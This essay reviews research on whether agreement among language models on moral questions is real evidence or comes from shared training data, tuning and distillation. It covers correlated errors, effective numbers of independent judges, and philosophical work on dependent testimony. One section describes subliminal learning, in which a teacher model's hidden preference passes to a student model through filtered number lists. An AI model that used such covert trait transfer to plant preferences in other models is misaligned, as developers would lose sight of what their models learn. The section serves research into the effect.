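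Fortier and colleagues tested more directly whether fine-tuning can give a model a new favorite metaphor. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics. The resulting model had clear favorites for four of the five topics tested, even though none of these comparisons appeared in the examples. They then added a single metaphor for each topic. When that metaphor was already the model's favorite, its share of answers rose to between 48% and 92%. The model did not use the food metaphors they added, such as one calling time a sandwich, and still called time a river in 48% of its answers.

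They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. That seems too strong, since their own model learned an implausible metaphor for time when the example appeared five to seven times. Commercial fine-tuning sets can contain millions of examples, so a company could easily repeat an idea that often. In a likely case from Parikh's results, OLMo 3.1 32B never said "serendipity" in 199 attempts as a base model, but said it 14% of the time after supervised fine-tuning.

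Two DeepSeek models show that models with the same pretraining can give different answers, and that a developer can change how conventional a model is without starting again. V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3.2 went through further training and a new reinforcement learning procedure. On Parikh's scale of unconventionality, V3-0324 scored 1.61 and V3.2 scored 3.23, the third highest of all 105 models. Their most frequent answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Some of the gap in scores reflects how widely V3.2 varies its answers. When Parikh set both models to give their most probable answer, the gap narrowed, but V3.2 still scored higher, at 2.03 against 1.48.

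### Learning from other models' outputs

Distillation can pass on a model's opinions as well as its skills. A developer collects a large set of prompts, has a strong "teacher" model answer them, discards the poor answers and trains a new model to reproduce the rest. The new model learns how to solve the problems, but it also learns the teacher's phrasing, favorite examples and views on whether an excuse is good enough, even if the developer doesn't intend it to. If two companies use the same teacher, their models can end up agreeing even if neither company has seen the other's work.

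Some open models are known to have been trained on the outputs of other organizations' models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes how this happened with OLMo 3. The reasoning version, Think, was trained on about 2.3 million worked answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. The general-purpose version, Instruct, started from a fine-tuned copy of Think and was then trained on examples from several sources, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If OLMo 3 agreed with GPT-4 and R1 on a moral question, we would be wrong to count their answers as three independent ones.

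The leading commercial developers publish much less about their data. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the Artificial Hivemind effect open, suggesting shared data pipelines or contamination from synthetic data as possibilities. In their experiment, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases. One model may have learned the phrase from the other's outputs, or both may have learned it from the same advertisements.

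Parikh tried to trace "serendipity" through OLMo's fine-tuning data and found it in only 395 of 2.15 million examples. Some of these were model-written demonstrations of how to use software tools, in which an imaginary random-word generator returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This fits the idea that OLMo learned to favor the word from another model's output, but it is only a correlation. Synthetic data also doesn't always make a model conventional. DeepSeek V3.2 is a counterexample, since model-written reasoning was used to train it or its predecessors.

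### When traits pass through unrelated data

Work on subliminal learning suggests that a student model can inherit a teacher model's opinions even when developers remove them from the teacher's answers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then fine-tuned a student model on the lists. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes said the cat.

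Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. In that case, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject tends to move its weights as a whole toward the teacher's. The team found no transfer between models that started with different weights. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the general result for animal preferences in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, with somewhat different effect sizes.

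Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. It depended on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and it vanished when they trained the whole model instead. It also depended on the context. In one test, wolves appeared in 50% of a student model's answers when the prompt opened with the same standard instruction as in fine-tuning, but in only 13% without it. The rate before fine-tuning was 9%.

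In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree that LoRA is necessary, because they produced the effect by retraining all of a small model's weights. They also found much weaker transfer between different models. They counted a run as showing transfer if the student preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student did, where the comparison students' teacher had no such preference. With number lists, 97% of runs passed when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, and the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points in those runs. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14% of runs passed, with a typical rise of 2.5 percentage points.

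Companies that pretrain their own models are therefore unlikely to pass many opinions to one another's models through data as bare as lists of numbers. The risk is greater for developers who build on the same published base model. Ordinary text may also carry more than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through prose that the researchers had filtered. Much of the text that developers use for distillation presumably contains openly stated opinions, which models can pick up without any hidden channel.

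### Evidence on value-laden questions

Experiments on open models show that pretraining, fine-tuning and other models' outputs can each create or strengthen shared habits. We can only infer that the same causes affect GPT, Claude and Gemini from their similar methods and results. Nearly all of the experiments used trees, numbers, metaphors or animals, so we don't know how much each cause contributes to agreement on moral questions.

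Karouzos and colleagues came closest to testing this. They had OLMo 3 models answer each prompt 16 times and used embeddings to measure how much the answers varied in meaning. Across 15 tasks, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety in the Think version, which had two teacher models, and 38% in the Instruct version, which had more sources. The loss was unusually large on PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, where Think lost 78%. Models given reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first kept 93% of the base model's variety across the 15 tasks.

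Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss of variety on PRISM to the narrow choice of teachers. That is plausible, but Think and Instruct differed in more than the number of their teachers, and Instruct ended up with slightly less variety than Think overall. The study also measures variety within one model, and two models could still disagree with each other even if each always repeats one answer.

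Someone who believes in moral convergence could reply that the lost answers were mostly bad ones. This is sometimes true on tasks with checkable answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that on one set of programming problems, 38% of the lost variety was among correct answers, and the rest came from making fewer mistakes. On a test of following instructions, 83% was among correct answers. Nobody can separate the two kinds of loss on contested moral questions without first deciding which answers are correct.

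Researchers could test the causes of moral agreement more directly by taking two base models with different pretraining, fine-tuning copies of each on moral answers from two different teachers, and testing all four resulting models on new dilemmas. Similar verdicts from models with the same teacher would point to distillation as a cause, while similar verdicts from models with the same base would point to pretraining. If all four models agreed even where the teachers had disagreed, a shared teacher or base model couldn't explain the agreement, but text that appeared in both pretraining datasets still could.

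## What agreement between dependent sources is worth as evidence

Shared data, tuning and outputs make models more alike, but we still need to know how much less their agreement is worth as a result. Suppose ten models judge the same act. Each calls it wrong with probability 0.7 if it is wrong and 0.3 if it is not, and all ten call it wrong. The strength of this evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the models are independent, we can multiply their probabilities:

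$$\frac{0.7^{10}}{0.3^{10}}=\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{10}\approx 4{,}800$$

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all ten are repeating one common source, such as a popular view in their training text, and that this source is exactly as reliable as a single model. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.7^{10}+0.5\times 0.7}{0.5\times 0.3^{10}+0.5\times 0.3}\approx 2.4$$

If the source would say "wrong" with probability 0.7 whatever the truth, the last 0.3 becomes 0.7 and the ratio drops to about 1.04.

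| Where the ten verdicts come from | Chance of unanimity if the act is wrong | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the act is wrong, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 2.8% | 0.0006% | about 4,800 | 99.98% |
| 50% chance of a common source, as reliable as one model | 36.4% | 15.0% | about 2.4 | 71% |
| 50% chance of a common source that ignores the truth | 36.4% | 35.0% | about 1.04 | 51% |

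A 50% chance of a common source removes nearly all of the evidence, rather than half of it. Ten independent models of this quality would rarely be unanimous, so their unanimity is a strong sign that they share a source. Even a 1% chance of an equally reliable common source would cut the ratio from 4,800 to about 12.

In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how much disagreement independent advisers should show. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two should be on each side in about 61% of cases. If 20 models almost never split, either the questions are very easy or the models are not independent.

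None of the ratios in the table is below 1. Dependence takes away support for the shared answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is false. Unanimity would count against the answer only if the common source produced the verdict "wrong" more often for innocent acts than for wrong ones.

### Mistakes that models share

We can use questions with known answers to check whether models make errors independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at cases where two models were both wrong, which excludes agreement on correct answers. On Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford, they compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Two models choosing among the wrong options at random would match 33% of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time on average. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 open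 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. On Helm, coming from the same company raised the rate of matching errors by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5. These shared errors are evidence against the moral-convergence reading, which predicts that models will make different mistakes.

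The chance figures are probably too low, though. Good multiple-choice questions include a tempting wrong option, which would attract independent students too. And if the answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will give the same correct answer to those questions and all be marked wrong.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, converted shared errors into an equivalent number of independent sources. They took five small open models, prompted each in two ways to get ten judges, and had them choose the better of two answers. They then compared the choices with trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. For *n* judges with average correlation ρ̄, the effective number is

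$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}=\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21}\approx 3.5$$

Stronger judges did worse by this measure. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Frontier and open models shared few errors, so adding five open-model judges to a panel of six frontier judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

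Putting 3.5 in place of 10 in the worked example can overstate the value of a unanimous vote, because the formula describes how much the judges' average varies. If there is a 50% chance that the models share an equally reliable common source, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, which makes ten models equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Raising 7/3 to that power gives a ratio of 4.7, almost twice the true figure of 2.4.

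### Hard questions or shared bias?

The most serious criticism of this research is in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, where Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that the usual null models ignore how much questions differ in difficulty. Two of them helped to start the research. Nikhil Garg worked on the study of correlated errors, and Manish Raghavan worked on the original theory of monoculture in hiring.

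If every question were equally hard, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time would both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of questions. But if half the questions were so easy that neither model missed them, and each model got 60% of the rest right, both would be wrong on half of 0.4 × 0.4, or 8%, of questions. Joint errors would be twice as common as in the first case, even though on any given question one model's mistake wouldn't make the other's more likely.

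To allow for this, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that model *j* gets item *i* right is

$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i)$$

Here θ is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the item is, *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. They fitted this to data from the same two leaderboards and measured the remaining correlation. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

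But the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so it can mistake monoculture for difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models looked independent, because the method classed any question they all missed as hard. When the researchers added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right, the correlation between OpenAI's models reappeared. They also proved that a flexible enough null model can fit any pattern of agreement while treating the models as independent. They could not tell whether the Helm models form a monoculture. They concluded that there is some monoculture on the Hugging Face leaderboard, because the models there clustered more by developer and family than by skill in particular subjects.

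One way around the problem is to measure difficulty with something other than the models under study. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used 1,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Simulated independent judges with the same error rates reached 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the real panel reached only 72%. Grouping the items by how much people disagreed about them explained only 7% to 14% of this gap. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues made a similar adjustment for their frontier judges, using the open models' errors to measure difficulty, and the correlation barely changed on their main dataset.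 Both checks suggest that difficulty does not fully explain the shared errors, though a question can be hard for models without being hard for people, or hard for strong models without being hard for weak ones.

The problem is much worse in ethics. If every model says that breaking a promise to a dying friend is wrong, the case may be easy or the models may share a bias, and their agreement fits both explanations equally well. For factual questions, an answer key can eventually show which explanation is right. We could use human disagreement to measure how difficult moral questions are, as Kohli did for sentences, but treating the human majority as correct assumes that people's shared moral views are true.

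### When consensus does help

Agreement can still be good evidence when errors differ enough. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic and Moonshot solve the same problems separately. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.68 for repeated answers from one model. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, the four models' most common answer was right 70% of the time, while the most common of 32 answers from a single model was right 43% of the time.

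When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, but only 77% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some of the unanimous errors came from shared conventions, such as giving a quantity in the unit textbooks normally use when the question required another.

Liu calls the rate of unanimous error the shared-error floor. For *M* models it is

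$$F=s^{M}\times\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^{M}\right]$$

where *p* is the chance that a model gets a particular question right and *s* is the chance that a mistaken model gives the most popular wrong answer. In mathematics there are many ways to be wrong, so *s* is usually small and mistaken models rarely agree. But if the only options are "wrong" and "not wrong", every mistaken model gives the same answer and *s* is 1. Yes-or-no verdicts are therefore a poor place to look for informative moral agreement. A question with many possible answers, such as how much compensation someone owes, would give mistaken models more room to differ.

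### Do dependent opinions count at all?

Philosophers asked a similar question about human experts well before language models existed. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers seem to add nothing to the guru's own opinion, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru. To show why, let *X* and *Y* be the events that two experts believe a hypothesis *H*:

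$$\frac{P(X\text{ and }Y\mid H)}{P(X\text{ and }Y\mid \text{not }H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,\,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\,\text{not }H)}$$

The last fraction is what the second expert adds. A blind follower agrees with the guru whether or not *H* is true, so the fraction is 1. It is also 1 for a follower who agrees only 80% of the time, as long as the rate is the same for true and false beliefs. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A model that departs from its sources at random would also be a non-discriminating reflector, so occasional disagreement between models doesn't make their agreement informative.

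According to Goldman, a second opinion adds support if its holder might have avoided the first person's mistake. That can happen if the second person reached the belief by a separate route, or heard the first person's reasons and checked them critically. Suppose the second person accepts all of the first person's correct answers and rejects half of the incorrect ones. The second person is then twice as likely to agree with a correct answer as with an incorrect one (1/0.5), so their agreement doubles the likelihood ratio.

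Jennifer Lackey rejects the general rule that dependent opinions add nothing, in work from 2013 that Barnett discusses at length in *Belief Dependence*. A person who relies on a source may still assess its reliability and watch for signs of error, and this gives the second opinion some weight. Lackey agrees that mere parroting adds nothing, but she thinks this is because a parrot is not a rational believer, so we don't need a separate principle about dependence to explain this.

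Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is rational. Millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. Even if they all discovered the method separately, we should be only 90% confident when they agree that a chicken is male, as we would be after hearing from one of them. For Barnett, the value of agreement as evidence depends on whether we could have predicted it in advance, so a second opinion adds nothing if we could predict it with certainty from the first.

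This case fits language models better than the guru does. Even if companies don't copy one another, applying similar methods to similar text can make their models' agreement lose its value as evidence. Lackey's point still matters, because a model that checked the moral claims it had read and rejected the bad ones would add something to its sources. It is unclear whether current models do this, and on at least one task, reasoning did not work as an independent check. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell slightly.

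The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, states that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) replaces the assumption of independence, because common causes such as shared evidence affect many voters at once. On its version of the theorem, "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". If the shared evidence points the right way on 80% of questions, even an enormous crowd will be right only about 80% of the time. The same limit would apply to adding more models trained on the same text.

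### Might the common source be right?

A common source can still be reliable. Most people learned multiplication from similar textbooks, and that is no reason to doubt that 7 × 8 is 56. If all ten models in the worked example repeated a source that was right 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 99, which is strong evidence. The training text might even be a better moral guide than any single author, since it combines the views of millions of people whose errors may partly cancel out.

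This is a good reply to the claim that shared origins make agreement worthless. But a single model would have given the same ratio of 99, so the other nine add nothing. Anyone can also check an arithmetic textbook by counting out seven rows of eight, so our trust in it doesn't depend on how many people agree with it. To trust the moral views in the training text as much, we would need a comparable reason to think they tend to be true.

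Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) challenges realism, the view that moral truths hold independently of what anyone thinks or feels. Evolution has strongly influenced what humans value. If it did so without regard to independent moral truths, our values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. If realists say instead that evolution favored ancestors who could perceive moral truths, they are making a scientific claim, and Street thinks there is a better explanation. Ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring for children was independently good.

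Street proposes that we give up realism and hold that moral truth depends on our own attitudes, rather than conclude that our moral beliefs are false. Some realists reply that evolution pushed us toward survival and cooperation, which really are good, so our values could match the truth even if our ancestors didn't perceive it. Street objects that this reply assumes some of the values whose reliability is in question.

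The argument also applies to models. Neither pretraining nor post-training rewards moral truth as such, so models can reach it only if their sources contain it or if their reasoning can improve on those sources. On Street's view, there is no independent moral truth for models to converge on, and agreement with human attitudes might be the only kind of accuracy possible.

Human moral agreement also has shared origins, including evolution, religion and schooling, so if monoculture discredits the models' consensus, it seems to discredit ours. We should accept part of this objection and discount human agreement too, but Kohli's estimates suggest that the discount for models should be larger. Ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent models.

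That comparison favors people. The answer key was the annotators' own majority view, so they could never all be marked wrong on the same question. The estimate also drew labels at random from the whole group, so it missed any tendency for two particular people to make the same mistakes. Still, some human societies developed their moral views with little contact, and people within one society can have opposing interests, as slaves and slaveholders did. Agreement between such groups deserves more weight than agreement between ten models trained on the same accounts of them. Anyone who has already taken human moral opinion into account also risks counting it twice when a model repeats it.

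### Observations that would favor each reading

Agreement between models trained on separate corpora would be strong evidence for the moral-convergence reading if the corpora conflict. Researchers could extend the proposed test of a model trained only on a slaveholding society's writings by adding a second model, trained on the writings of a tradition that had little contact with that society. The two models would share no raters or synthetic data. If both gave the same verdict where their corpora conflict, they would have reached it by the separate routes that Goldman describes.

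That experiment would need two controls. The first is to ask both models questions with no correct answer, such as which tree to name. If they also converge on those, something in the training method may be the cause. The second is to ask about facts the corpora get wrong. If a model can't correct its sources about the causes of disease, we learn little from its failure to correct them about slavery.

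Shared departures from the moral views in the training data would also be informative, because a model that only repeats its sources can't depart from them. Kirgis found that models put less weight on loyalty and authority than the average American does, but this may reflect the values of the writers and raters they learned from. The difference would be better evidence of moral convergence if it also appeared in models tuned by raters with very different values, and if it grew as models became more capable while the tuning stayed the same. If its direction changed with the raters, that would favor the monoculture explanation.

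Researchers can also look for shared moral errors without knowing the right answers. They can describe the same case in two ways that differ only in a morally irrelevant respect, such as the order of the options or the language it is written in. A model that gives opposite verdicts must be wrong at least once, even if we don't know which time. If models from different companies reverse their verdicts on the same cases, they probably share a bias, and their agreement elsewhere deserves less weight. It deserves more weight if they reverse on different cases, because their errors are then more independent.
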